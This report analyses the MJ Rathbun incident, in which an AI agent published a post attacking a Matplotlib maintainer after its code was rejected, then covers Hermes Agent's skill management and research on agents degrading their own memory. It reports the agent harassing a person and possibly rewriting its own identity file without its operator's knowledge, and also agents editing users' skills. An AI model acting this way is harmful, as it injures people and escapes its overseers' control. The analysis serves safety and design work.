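Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, describes how a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the submission, the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him by name. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the identity file itself among the systems implicated. The incident's entry in the database's *SOUL.md* is dated 11 February 2026.

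In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners to learn how the project works. In later discussion, they decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging from anyone.

At that point nobody had claimed the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, and its SOUL.md wasn't public. Shambaugh thought that either a person had prompted the attack, perhaps by writing something about retaliation into SOUL.md, or the behaviour had emerged from the file without anyone intending it. In the second case, the agent could have taken the rejection as an attack on its purpose, and the default instructions to be resourceful and have opinions could have led it to retaliate. Shambaugh stressed that the agent could edit this file and might have redefined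 its own personality, but said this wasn't known to have happened.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. Shambaugh quoted the statement at length in a follow-up post, preserved in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). According to the operator, MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. The operator reported supervising it with messages of five to ten words. When it reported comments on its contributions, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published.

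The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that it was still unclear why the operator let the agent run for six more days after the attack.

GitHub's public record shows that the account submitted the code and responded to the rejection with the attack. Nearly everything else depends on the operator, whom nobody has been able to verify. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had only pretended to be an agent.

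The figure was high partly because of the pace of the activity. The code submission, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous 59-hour stretch, and the agent produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them. Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's statement, unlike the agent's posts, had spelling errors and a wandering style. This is decent evidence that a model wrote the attack, but weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, since the operator could have sent the agent a short private message at any time.

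### Which lines did the agent write?

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and it includes a rule against being unpleasant to people. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. But it differs greatly from OpenClaw's default SOUL.md.

Shambaugh compared two explanations for the differences. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, or the agent may have gradually introduced them through repeated edits. The main evidence for the first is that some lines contain mistakes and sound as if a person wrote them. The evidence for the second includes the default invitation to edit the file, the lack of supervision, and many lines that read like AI writing.

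OpenClaw's personality guide may be another source for those lines. MJ Rathbun's file has nine "core truths," and six of them closely follow the guide's rewrite prompt, often word for word. A seventh adapts a line in the default template. The remaining two, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech," are the ones whose origin the operator couldn't explain.

| Text in MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md | Closest OpenClaw text | Evidence about the writer |
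|---|---|---|
| Six core truths, on direct answers, strong opinions, brevity, bluntness, swearing and humour | Rewrite prompt in the personality guide | Fits an agent rewriting the file at the operator's request |
| "Be resourceful" | Default template | OpenClaw's idea, in stronger language |
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | None | The grammatical mistake points to a person |
| "Champion Free Speech" | None | The text below it misspells "amendment," which points to a person, but the operator didn't know when the line appeared or changed |
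| "Don't stand down" | None | The operator didn't know when it appeared or changed |

A small difference in pronouns supports the idea that a model worked from the rewrite prompt. The user in the prompt asks the agent to speak up "If I'm about to do something dumb." MJ Rathbun's file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." That line is in the agent's voice, though almost everywhere else the file addresses the agent as "you." A model might well switch the pronouns this way when turning a user's request into a description of itself. But the guide is undated, so its prompt may have appeared after the file, and both may draw on an older text.

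If the operator did paste in that prompt, the agent wrote much of its own identity file, but only because a person asked it to, which is quite different from the random drift that Shambaugh described. The prompt could also explain why MJ Rathbun's file has none of the cautions about public actions that appear in both published versions of OpenClaw's template. The agent could have removed them by following the instruction to delete rules that sound corporate, though the operator could also have removed them by hand.

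The misspelled free-speech line probably came from a person, since current models rarely make that kind of mistake. There's very little evidence about who wrote "Don't stand down," the line that seems most relevant to an agent whose work has just been rejected. It goes on to tell the agent not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The operator said that the agent had spent time early on connected to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and assumed that some of the changes had happened there, but nothing public confirms this.

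In a post about its configuration, the agent MJ Rathbun wrote of SOUL.md, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Its own account therefore doesn't settle who wrote the file. The agent may have had no record of earlier edits to consult.

That post also included a copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's except that the last several lines were missing. The operator's copy ends with the invitation to edit the file and the request to tell the user about any changes. The agent may have cut its quotation short. But Shambaugh cites both lines, the invitation as evidence that the agent edited the file and the request as evidence that it didn't, because the operator would have heard about the edit.

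The second of these, the request that the agent notify its operator, is weak in any case. A model can ignore the request, and an operator who followed the agent through its blog to avoid getting messages from it could easily have missed a notice.

It's also uncertain how much the disputed lines mattered. Shambaugh explained the attack by citing the instructions to have strong opinions, be resourceful, call things out and champion free speech, and the description of the agent as a god. The first three instructions have close equivalents in OpenClaw's own texts. The operator's messages, which told the agent to respond however it liked, could also have contributed. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same agent faces the same rejection with and without the line "Don't stand down."

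Shambaugh argued that the exact scenario doesn't matter much, because harassment by agents now takes little effort whether or not a person steers it. That's a fair view for the targets of such attacks, but for people who design runtimes, the scenario affects which remedy would work. A read-only SOUL.md would have stopped the agent from adding a line on its own, but not the operator from typing one. It would also have made responsibility clearer, because every word in the file would have been the operator's.

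The workspace's git repository on the operator's machine may contain earlier versions of SOUL.md, which could show roughly when "Don't stand down" first appeared. They might not show who added it if the operator and the agent committed under the same name.

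## Skills that the agent writes: growth, pruning and ownership

An agent usually has one identity file and a handful of memory files, but its library of skills can keep growing. Hermes Agent writes many of its own skills, and by April 2026 its developer, Nous Research, was worried about libraries filling up with near-duplicates. It added the Curator, a background process that archives unused skills. Nous Research has since revised the Curator's rules several times, partly to save users money and partly because the runtime couldn't distinguish the agent's skills from the user's.

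### From a finished task to a skill

Suppose a user asks Hermes Agent to put a website on a test server. The first attempt fails because a setting is missing, and the agent tries other approaches until one works. The system prompt instructs the model to record workflows like this for reuse. Nous Research's *Skills System* lists the usual occasions for saving a skill: the agent has worked out a multi-step procedure worth repeating, it has found a way past errors or dead ends, or the user has corrected its approach. An earlier version in Chinese, Nous Research's *Skills 系统*, also suggested saving a skill after a successful task with five or more tool calls. The current version gives no number, so the model has to judge what is worth keeping.

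The model saves a skill by calling the `skill_manage` tool with a name and the full text of SKILL.md. The runtime writes the file to the user's skills folder. The model can also use the tool to patch a sentence in an existing skill, rewrite the whole text, add supporting files such as scripts, or delete the skill. None of this needs permission unless the user has turned on the `skills.write_approval` setting.

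Nous Research wants skills to contain "lessons, not logs." In the website example, a good entry would tell the agent to set the server's region before deploying and briefly explain why. It would leave out the date, the error messages and the story of the failed attempts. The tool warns the model about some common faults, including text full of issue numbers, more than 60 reference files, and a main file longer than about 24,000 characters, but it saves the skill anyway. The check is stricter for skills contributed to Hermes Agent's own repository. According to Nous Research's *software development hermes agent skill authoring*, reviewers reject contributions that break the project's writing standards.

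Even if the agent saves nothing during the conversation, a background review may add to its memory or skills. About once every ten agent turns, the runtime starts a second copy of the agent to review the work and decide what to save. The copy uses the same model and credentials as the original but has only the memory and skill tools, so it can't run commands or browse the web.

Nous Research reworked this review in version 0.12.0, according to the release notes reproduced in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.4.30* (2026). The new instructions are "class-first," meaning that the review should focus on kinds of task and avoid writing a separate skill for each incident. They also favour updating a skill that the agent has just loaded. If the agent had opened a general deployment skill before it ran into the missing setting, the review would probably add the lesson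 to that skill.

### How a saved skill comes back

In later sessions, the new skill appears in the prompt's list of skills, which Nous Research estimates at about 3,000 tokens. When the user asks for another deployment, the model has to match the request to the skill's description and call the `skill_view` tool to load the full text. That text then stays in the conversation for the rest of the session. The model loads supporting files one at a time, as needed.

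The user can also type the skill's name as a slash command, and the runtime loads the text without waiting for the model to choose it.

The runtime keeps a usage file with an entry for every skill except those that ship with Hermes Agent ("bundled" skills) and those the user has installed from an online registry ("hub" skills). Each entry records how many times the agent has viewed, used and patched the skill, and when it last did each. The Curator uses these dates to decide which skills to archive.

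### Why Nous Research added the Curator

Nous Research's *Curator* explains that without maintenance, a skill library ends up with "dozens of narrow near-duplicates that pollute the catalog and waste tokens." An agent that solves three deployment problems in three separate sessions might write three deployment skills. Each adds a line to every later prompt, and their descriptions may be hard to tell apart. If the agent corrects a shared mistake in one skill, the mistake remains in the other two.

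The developer teknium1 (2026), in *feat(curator): background skill maintenance (issue #7816)*, proposed the Curator on 26 April as one half of a solution. The class-first instructions would reduce the number of near-duplicates that the agent wrote, and the Curator would deal with those that still accumulated. The proposal also set limits on what the Curator could do:

- It would never touch bundled or hub skills.
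- It would archive skills but never delete them.
- It would leave pinned skills alone, and only the user could pin one.
- It would run apart from the main conversation, so it wouldn't disturb the provider's saved computation for that session.

The Curator was going to run daily. While the proposal was still open, teknium1 changed the interval to a week, arguing that most skills don't change several times a day and that a daily review would be "pure cost without benefit."

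The Curator shipped in version 0.12.0 on 30 April 2026. In a comment, teknium1 reported trying the final design in three live runs on real skill collections, but didn't give the results or say whether the agents worked better afterwards.

### Active, stale and archived

The Curator starts only if at least seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for at least two hours. On a new installation, it waits a week before its first run, which gives the user time to look through the library or turn the Curator off. A dry run shows what the Curator would do but changes no files.

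Every skill the Curator manages starts as active. After 14 days without use, the Curator marks it as stale, and after 30 days it moves the skill's folder to an archive. A stale skill becomes active again if the agent uses it. An archived skill no longer appears in the prompt's skill list, so the agent has no information about it, but the user can restore it with one command. These steps run as ordinary code, without a model.

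The Curator skips any skill that the user has pinned or that a scheduled job refers to, even if the job is paused. It also won't archive a skill with no recorded uses until the skill is at least 14 days old, because Nous Research considers zero uses "absence of evidence, not proof the skill is disposable." The ordinary 30-day limit would usually protect a new skill for longer than that.

In a second, optional phase, a model reads the skills and decides whether to keep, patch, merge or archive each one. It can combine overlapping skills into a broader "umbrella" skill. Nous Research has added a rule for skills that come with scripts or reference files. The model must either move those files and correct every path to them, or leave the skill intact. Otherwise, a merged skill might include instructions to run a script that is no longer there.

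Nous Research has also restricted the model's tools in this phase. In the original design, the model archived a skill by moving its folder with a terminal command. In the current version, the model has no terminal, and when it archives a skill that it has merged into another, it has to name the other skill.

### How the rules changed after release

Much has changed from the April proposal and release notes, through the 19 May 2026 copy of the documentation, to the current version.

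| Rule | April 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging by a model | Part of every run | Part of every run | Off by default |
| Days without use before a skill is stale, then archived | 30, then 90 | 30, then 90 | 14, then 30 |
| Skills the Curator manages | All except bundled and hub skills | All except bundled and hub skills | Only skills with an explicit marker |
| Agent's edits to a pinned skill | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
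| Background review's edits to bundled and hub skills | Not blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

Merging became optional in version 0.17.0 on 19 June. According to the release notes, copied in *chore(deps): update dependency nousresearch/hermes-agent to v2026.6.19* (2026), this saves money. A full pass typically takes 50 to 100 model calls. Under the old default, each installation made these calls about once a week using the model its user had configured, so the saving goes to the user. Merging is also optional because, according to the current documentation, it makes "broad structural changes to your library."

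This is a sensible default for cost, but it makes the Curator less effective against near-duplicates. The remaining phase checks only when the agent last used a skill. If an agent alternates among its three deployment skills, all three stay active indefinitely. By default, Hermes Agent therefore depends on the background review to avoid writing overlapping skills.

Nous Research hasn't explained why it shortened the time limits. The shorter limits keep the list in the prompt smaller, and they could partly make up for the lack of merging. But the Curator also archives more skills that are useful but rarely needed. For example, if a user prepares an expenses report every two months, the skill for it would have stayed in the library under the old limits. Now the Curator archives it before each use unless the user pins it or attaches it to a scheduled job.

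The current documentation is inconsistent about these limits. Its settings list gives 14 and 30 days, but in a later passage skills still become stale after 30 days and are archived after 90. The longer limits match teknium1's proposal and the May copy of Nous Research's *Curator*, so they are almost certainly left over from the older text.

Another leftover helps to date the change. A passage about handing skills over to the Curator, a feature absent from the May documentation, refers to a "90-day window." Whoever wrote it after May seems to have been working with the old limits, so Nous Research probably shortened them after that.

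### Who owns a skill?

In May, the Curator treated a skill as the agent's own if its name was on neither the list of bundled skills nor the list of hub skills. This included skills written entirely by the user.

In its May documentation, Nous Research warned that the Curator couldn't tell "a hand-authored skill you rely on for private workflows" from one that the agent had saved. It advised users to do a dry run and pin anything important before the first real pass. But near the top of the same page, it stated that the Curator reviewed only skills "the agent itself authored," so a user who stopped reading there could easily have left a hand-written skill exposed.

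In the current version, the Curator may manage a skill only if the skill has a stored record called a provenance marker. Only the background review sets this marker automatically, when it creates a new skill. If the agent saves a skill during a conversation, the runtime records it differently, so the Curator leaves it alone. The Curator also leaves alone any file that the user wrote by hand, because it has no marker.

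Nous Research says it excludes skills created in conversations because "skills you ask for belong to you." That makes sense when a user has asked for a skill, for example with the `/learn` command, which turns documents or a finished task into one. But the system prompt also encourages the model to save skills unprompted during a conversation. The runtime treats these as the user's too, although the user may never have noticed them. The marker therefore records which process created a skill, and that doesn't always show whose idea it was.

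### The example of 43 managed and 112 unmanaged skills

Nous Research illustrates the effect with a sample status report for a library of 155 skills. The Curator manages 43 of them, of which 41 are active and two are stale. The other 112 are unmanaged:

- The agent created 78 during conversations.
- The remaining 34 have records from before the marker existed.

So the Curator manages only about 28% of this library. The other 72% will stay in the catalogue however long they go unused. Merging wouldn't help much either, because it covers only managed skills. If the background review wrote one deployment skill and the agent wrote a similar one during a conversation, the Curator won't combine them.

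This example is illustrative, and other users' proportions will differ, but it shows the drawback of the safer rule. In May, the Curator might have archived a skill that the user had written and still wanted. Now it leaves most of the sample library alone, including many skills that the agent wrote itself. Nous Research acknowledges that a large library "can look fully curated while most of it is untouchable."

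The user can fix this with the `adopt` command, which hands over particular skills or all of them at once. Adoption doesn't restart the inactivity clock. If the user in this example adopted all 112 skills after leaving half of them untouched for two months, the next run would archive that half. A preview option lists the skills first.

The runtime could try to infer from the usage file which of the 34 older skills the agent wrote, but Nous Research has decided against this. The documentation's sample entry has 34 views, 12 uses and 3 patches. Those counts would be the same whether the agent wrote the skill and corrected it three times or a user wrote it and the agent made the three corrections. Any number of patches would prove only that the agent maintains the skill, and the entry's creation date doesn't identify the writer.

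Nous Research concludes that an automatic guess "would eventually archive something you hand-wrote." It also warns users not to read too much into the field name `created_by`. The runtime uses the field only to decide what the Curator may manage. Adopting a skill changes that permission but doesn't establish who wrote the text.

### Pinning blocks deletion but not edits

Users can pin a skill they want to keep. According to the release notes for version 0.12.0, pinning blocked all writes to the skill through `skill_manage`, as well as writes by the Curator.

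Nous Research had relaxed the rule by 19 May. The tool still could not delete a pinned skill, but it could now patch or rewrite one. Nous Research made the change so that an agent could correct a mistake in a pinned skill immediately, without the user having to unpin the skill and pin it again.

The current documentation contains both rules. One sentence describes pinned skills as "off-limits" to the agent's tool, but according to a later section, the tool can still edit them. The looser rule is newer, since the strict one matches the April release notes and the detailed description of the looser one first appears in May. The documentation also recommends pinning a skill to protect it "from ever being touched," but pinning no longer prevents edits.

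Its advice for users who want to freeze a skill's wording is also wrong. It tells them to edit the file in a text editor, but the agent can still change the wording afterwards. Users could instead require approval for skill edits and reject unwanted ones, or make the file read-only in the operating system. Elsewhere, Nous Research recommends file permissions for shared skills that must not change.

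### The background review can edit other people's skills

The commit that introduced `skill_manage`, *feat*, included the sentence "The agent can modify or delete any skill." For the first few months the background review had much the same freedom, which Nous Research later treated as a fault. Its *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)* (2026) lists a fix that stopped the review and the Curator from overwriting bundled and hub skills.

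The fix made sense because a single stray edit by the background review could stop a bundled skill from receiving future corrections. When Hermes Agent updates, the runtime compares each bundled skill with the version it originally installed. If the two differ, it treats the skill as customised by the user and no longer updates it, even if the background review made the change on its own.

Nous Research has since reversed this policy for the background review. The review can now patch, rewrite and add files to any skill it learns from, including bundled, installed, hand-written and pinned ones. The stated purpose is to put each lesson in the skill that governs the task, "whoever wrote it." The review can still archive only unpinned skills that the Curator manages.

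If an agent learns that a step in an installed skill for deploying websites no longer works, correcting that step is better than writing a second deployment skill. The ban on editing installed skills may well have produced some of the near-duplicates that Nous Research wanted to avoid.

Updates are still a problem, though. Nous Research confirms that once the review has edited a skill, the skill counts as locally modified and updates stop overwriting it. A user could miss an important correction from the skill's original developer because their own agent had changed one sentence months earlier. They first have to notice the problem. They can then force the update for a hub skill or restore the original for a bundled one, but either way they lose the agent's edit.

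Keeping skills in a separate folder doesn't stop the agent from editing them. LumaDock, a hosting company, tells teams to put shared skills in a second folder because, it says, the agent's learning process writes only to the agent's own folder. But according to Nous Research, the agent creates new skills in its own folder and edits existing ones wherever it finds them. If a team's agents can all write to a shared folder, what one agent learns may change the instructions for all of them.

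Nous Research made it harder for the runtime to delete a skill that the user wrote, but easier for it to rewrite one. A bad rewrite can be more serious than a deletion because it gives the agent wrong instructions, whereas an agent that is missing a skill usually has to work the task out again.

### The change ledger and rollback

Nous Research relies on a ledger to make these broader permissions safer. The runtime adds an entry whenever the agent changes a skill through `skill_manage`, the Curator archives a skill, or the user runs a maintenance command. Each entry records who made the change, the type of change, and which files it affected. The runtime also stores the earlier contents of those files.

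A user who finds a bad edit can list the ledger entries for that skill and reverse one without changing anything else. This works even if the agent has deleted the skill. The runtime saves the current files before it restores the old ones, and it cancels the rollback if it can't save them.

In May the only equivalent was a snapshot of the whole library, taken before each Curator run. Restoring one also undid every other change made since the snapshot. Hermes Agent still takes these snapshots before it merges skills, but now keeps two by default instead of five.

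The ledger has some limits:

- If the runtime can't write an entry, it makes the change anyway. Nous Research calls the ledger "telemetry, never a gate."
- Once the file passes 5 MB, the runtime compacts it and may discard the oldest entries.
- The user can turn it off.
- It seems to cover only changes made through the skill tool, the Curator and the maintenance commands. If the agent edits SKILL.md with its general file tools or a terminal, the ledger probably won't show it.

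The last gap doesn't affect the background review, which has only the memory and skill tools. Its edits appear in the ledger under the label "curator," which the runtime also uses for automatic archiving, so a user who wants to know what the review has rewritten has to check the type of action as well.

Like Letta's git history, the ledger helps only after someone notices a problem. Problems are harder to notice in skills than in most memory files because the agent opens a skill only for certain tasks. A mistake introduced in June might not affect anything until the user next needs that procedure in September.

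### Do agents load the skills they write?

Nous Research advertises on its website that the agent writes skills when it solves hard problems. A skill has no effect, apart from taking up a line in the prompt, unless the model opens it, so the website's claim that the agent "loads them automatically when similar tasks come up" is a little misleading.

Sceptics argue that agents often fail to use a skill when they should. LumaDock, a hosting company, has a troubleshooting section for users who write a skill and send a request that should match it, but whose agent "ignores the skill and answers from base capability instead." This advice is evidence that the failure occurs, but it doesn't measure how often.

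A capable model may try a familiar task, such as deploying a website, without opening the skill file for it. The skill's description might prompt the model to open the file, but Nous Research's own standard limits descriptions to 60 characters, and each one competes with every other description in the list. If several skills are near-duplicates, the model may open the wrong one, or open none because no description clearly fits.

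The Curator can then make the problem worse, because its usage data can't distinguish a useless skill from a useful one that the model keeps overlooking. The Curator archives both after 30 days, so the agent can no longer find the useful one and the user might never learn that it existed.

Hermes Agent has some ways to address this. Slash commands let the user load a skill directly, and a bundle loads several with one command. Both work well for people who know what is in their library, but they leave the user to remember the skills, which the agent was supposed to do by itself. Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) also records that version 0.23.4, from November, made the length of skill descriptions in the list configurable. Longer descriptions should make it easier to match a skill to a task, but they also lengthen the prompt in every session. Nous Research hasn't said whether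 complaints about unused skills prompted the change.

Hermes Agent's own data isn't enough to tell how often the model opens the right skill. The usage file counts the times the agent opened a skill but not the times it should have, so a skill with two views might have been relevant twice or fifty times.

A user could test this by saving a skill, then using new sessions to give the agent tasks that call for it but are worded differently. The view count would show how often the agent opened the skill. To find out whether the skill helped, the user would also need to run the same tasks without it. The published account of the Curator's three live runs doesn't include such a comparison, so it doesn't show whether a tidier library improves the agent's work.

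### Skills in Letta and OpenClaw

Letta tracks skills as well as memory in git, which records authorship better than Hermes Agent's usage file. For committed changes, the git log can show which lines of a skill came from the agent and which came from the user. That history remains when the agent and user take turns editing a skill, whereas Hermes Agent's marker puts the whole skill in one category.

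OpenClaw's default instructions encourage the agent to update its skills, but the workspace's git history records only committed changes. An owner who wants to know who wrote a skill therefore needs to set up regular commits before the agent starts editing.

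## Degradation without an attacker: what experiments show

An agent can degrade its own memory and skills through accumulated edits, with no attacker involved. Since 2025, researchers have compared agents with and without model-written text, mostly on benchmarks and research systems rather than on Letta, Hermes Agent or OpenClaw as people use them.

Degradation takes four main forms. Suppose an agent regularly deploys a website for its user:

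| Form | What happens to the stored text | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bloat | Entries and skills pile up, many of them stale or nearly identical | Each turn costs more, and the agent overlooks the deployment skill it already has |
| Loss of detail | The agent keeps rewriting its notes and leaves something out each time | The agent knows that deployments can fail but no longer knows which setting prevents it |
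| Wrong lessons | The agent saves a mistaken conclusion, or one that held only once, as a general rule | The agent makes the same mistake confidently in every session |
| Drift in behaviour | Many entries together change how the agent acts | The agent stops asking before it publishes, and no single line explains why |

One form of degradation can lead to another. A model that condenses bloated notes may drop the conditions attached to a lesson, so that advice meant for one server is applied to others where it is wrong.

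### Bloat: more skills, fewer of them opened

*Skill-Use* (2026) tested how library size affects skill use by installing 1, 10, 20 or 30 skills, with one suited to the task and the rest chosen at random. Models mostly used the right skill when it was the only one installed. They found it less often with ten installed, especially the weaker models, but going from ten to 30 changed little. In most of the failed runs with larger libraries, the model opened no skill. Hermes Agent users have the same problem when their agent ignores a skill that matches the request.

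Models also choose the wrong skill more often when libraries are much larger. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose correctly 96 to 98% of the time from 16 to 32 skills, 78% of the time from 128, and 64% from 256. Nous Research's sample library for Hermes Agent has 155 skills, which is between the last two sizes. But according to the survey, the size at which accuracy drops depends on how long the descriptions are and how much the skills overlap, so these figures don't give an error rate for Hermes Agent.

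Overlap between skills probably matters a lot for agents that write their own, since they tend to produce near-duplicates. In *SkillZip* (2026), one search method retrieved a similar but incorrect skill 8.5% of the time from a library of 200 and 48.2% from a library of 100,000. No personal agent has a library that large, but a small one full of near-duplicates could cause similar retrieval errors.

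Newer models may manage their skill libraries better. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compared GPT-4o with the more recent GPT-5.3-Codex as they worked through a series of tasks and saved skills. GPT-4o rarely used the skills it saved, while GPT-5.3-Codex saved fewer and used them more often.

Too much text can also be a problem when people write it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents on 87 professional tasks, each with skills written by people and a program to check the result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent program, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 18 or 19 percentage points on tasks with up to three skills, but only 10 on tasks with four or more. These groups of tasks had similar pass rates without skills, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The longest skills brought almost no gain, though only five tasks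 had skills that long.

### Loss of detail: 18,282 tokens become 122

In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues report the best-known example of lost detail. They ran an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email. The agent used an existing method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model keeps notes on useful strategies and rewrites them in full at each step. After 60 steps, the notes were long and moderately helpful. At the next step, the model replaced them with a short summary.

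| | Size of the notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without notes | none | 63.7% |
| Step 60, before the rewrite | 18,282 tokens | 66.7% |
| Step 61, after the rewrite | 122 tokens | 57.1% |

The rewrite removed more than 99% of the text. The notes had previously raised the agent's accuracy by 3.0 points, but with the rewritten notes its accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with no notes. This may be because a vague summary still steers the model but lacks the details that made the advice work.

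Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this "context collapse." One collapse doesn't show how often this happens, but they also tested full rewrites more systematically. Their own method, ACE, stores notes as separate items and adds or changes a few at a time. On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE raised the completion rate from 63.7% without notes to 76.2%. When they replaced the small edits with full rewrites, the rate rose only to 67.3%, so most of the benefit was lost.

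Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found similar losses with newer models. They used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from a few example grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without memory. They then had it update its memory after each of those 19, with the correct solutions available, and its accuracy on them fell to about 54%.

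The drop from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it might have missed some on a second attempt anyway. A wider test on 33 puzzles is a fairer comparison. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

To find the cause, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what the model could do when it updated its memory. They then tested it after 400 steps:

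| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrites existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only adds entries | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes entries, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds entries, and can't see earlier ones while writing | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The gap between rewriting and only adding could be chance, since scores for rewriting varied by about seven points between runs. The larger gaps are less likely to be chance. Deleting entries helped, so pruning and rewriting have quite different effects even though both count as maintenance. Hiding the earlier entries from the model helped even more, which suggests that a flawed note also distorts the notes the model writes after it. But hiding them isn't a practical remedy, because a model that can't see its notes can't avoid repeating them, and in one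 version of the test the notes outgrew the context window.

Length by itself did little harm. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. A user whose agent has a long memory may therefore lose more accuracy by having the agent condense everything than by leaving it long, although long notes still cost money on every turn.

More capable models also lost ground when they managed their own memory. The researchers gave a coding agent full freedom to inspect, revise and delete its notes:

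| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped all four models at first, and Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with it at the end. GPT-5.5 had little to gain from memory and finished ten points worse.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested seven memory frameworks, including Letta. Each fell from its best score in at least one setting. Such a drop can easily happen by chance, because the highest score in any series will usually have lower ones after it, so the result is weak evidence about Letta in particular.

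Other experiments suggest that agents should keep the original record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) replaced an agent's experience with a short account written by that agent, then passed the account to a successor. All six models lost knowledge. A chain of eight agents ended up knowing about as much as a single agent did after four rounds of experience. When agents could consult the full record while writing, their accounts recovered most of the knowledge that the other accounts had lost.

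*AnalogAgent* (2026) gives an example from circuit design. After 30 rounds of rewriting, an agent's notes on a failed simulation still described the error superficially but no longer included the simulator's output, which an engineer would need to find the fault.

This is a particular risk under Hermes Agent's tight memory limits. The experiments suggest that deleting a stale entry is usually safer than condensing several entries into one. Letta keeps the earlier wording in git, but that helps only if the agent looks there.

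### Wrong lessons that outlive their cause

A single bad entry can measurably reduce an agent's performance. In a simulated online shop, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that deleting one stored procedure raised the agent's success rate. The procedure had encouraged the agent to keep moving to the next page of results when it should have bought something.

Wrong lessons often start as correct ones. Across a series of 15 simulated science tasks, the same researchers compared memory that drew on one task at a time with memory that combined lessons from all tasks so far. The combined memory accumulated overgeneralised entries about five times as fast. A model labelled the entries, so the ratio is approximate, but the agent's scores also fell.

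A bad rule may come back after a user deletes it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, and its actions go into the record of the task. Later the agent reviews that record, treats the actions as normal practice and writes the same rule again. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. Letta and Hermes Agent offer background processes that review conversations, so a user who deletes a line may later find a similar one.

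Wang and colleagues also compared ways of storing experience, using three open models on household, shopping and science simulations. Agents that kept the original records did better than agents that kept only rules in seven of the nine combinations, and nearly tied with them in the other two. For example, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 50.7% of the shopping tasks with records and 38.3% with rules. Agents that kept only rules still did better than agents without memory in all nine. The best results mostly came from a design in which the agent writes guidance for the current task and throws it away afterwards.

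Even records can spread mistakes if they present failed attempts as good examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added errors to a driving agent's starting memory, and the agent's performance fell quickly within 500 runs.

### Instructions that were poor from the start

Some of the text agents write for themselves is unhelpful even before they rewrite it. In a separate part of SkillsBench, Li and colleagues had one agent read a task and write skills for it without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

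| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The poor results for self-written skills have mixed causes. The researchers read a sample of runs, and in ten of the twelve from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never mentioned the skills. An agent can't be misled by a skill it hasn't read, so part of the deficit probably comes from the set-up. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill also used up effort that should have gone into the task.

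Other runs did involve bad advice. A self-written skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object specified that the measurements were in millimetres, and the agent followed it and got an answer wrong by a factor of a thousand. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading too.

Other measurements found less harm. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), an earlier version of SkillsBench showed a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written skills. *Skill^∞* (2026) measured 42.9% with self-written skills and 45.5% without them. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. All the measurements show that untested skills don't help on average, but they differ on how much harm the skills do.

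The test also differs from how Hermes Agent works. Agents in SkillsBench write a skill for one known task and use it immediately, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out. Hermes Agent normally writes a skill after doing the work and keeps it for later tasks. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that self-written skills usually didn't help with investment tasks either, but noted that they might still be useful if agents could test and correct them over time.

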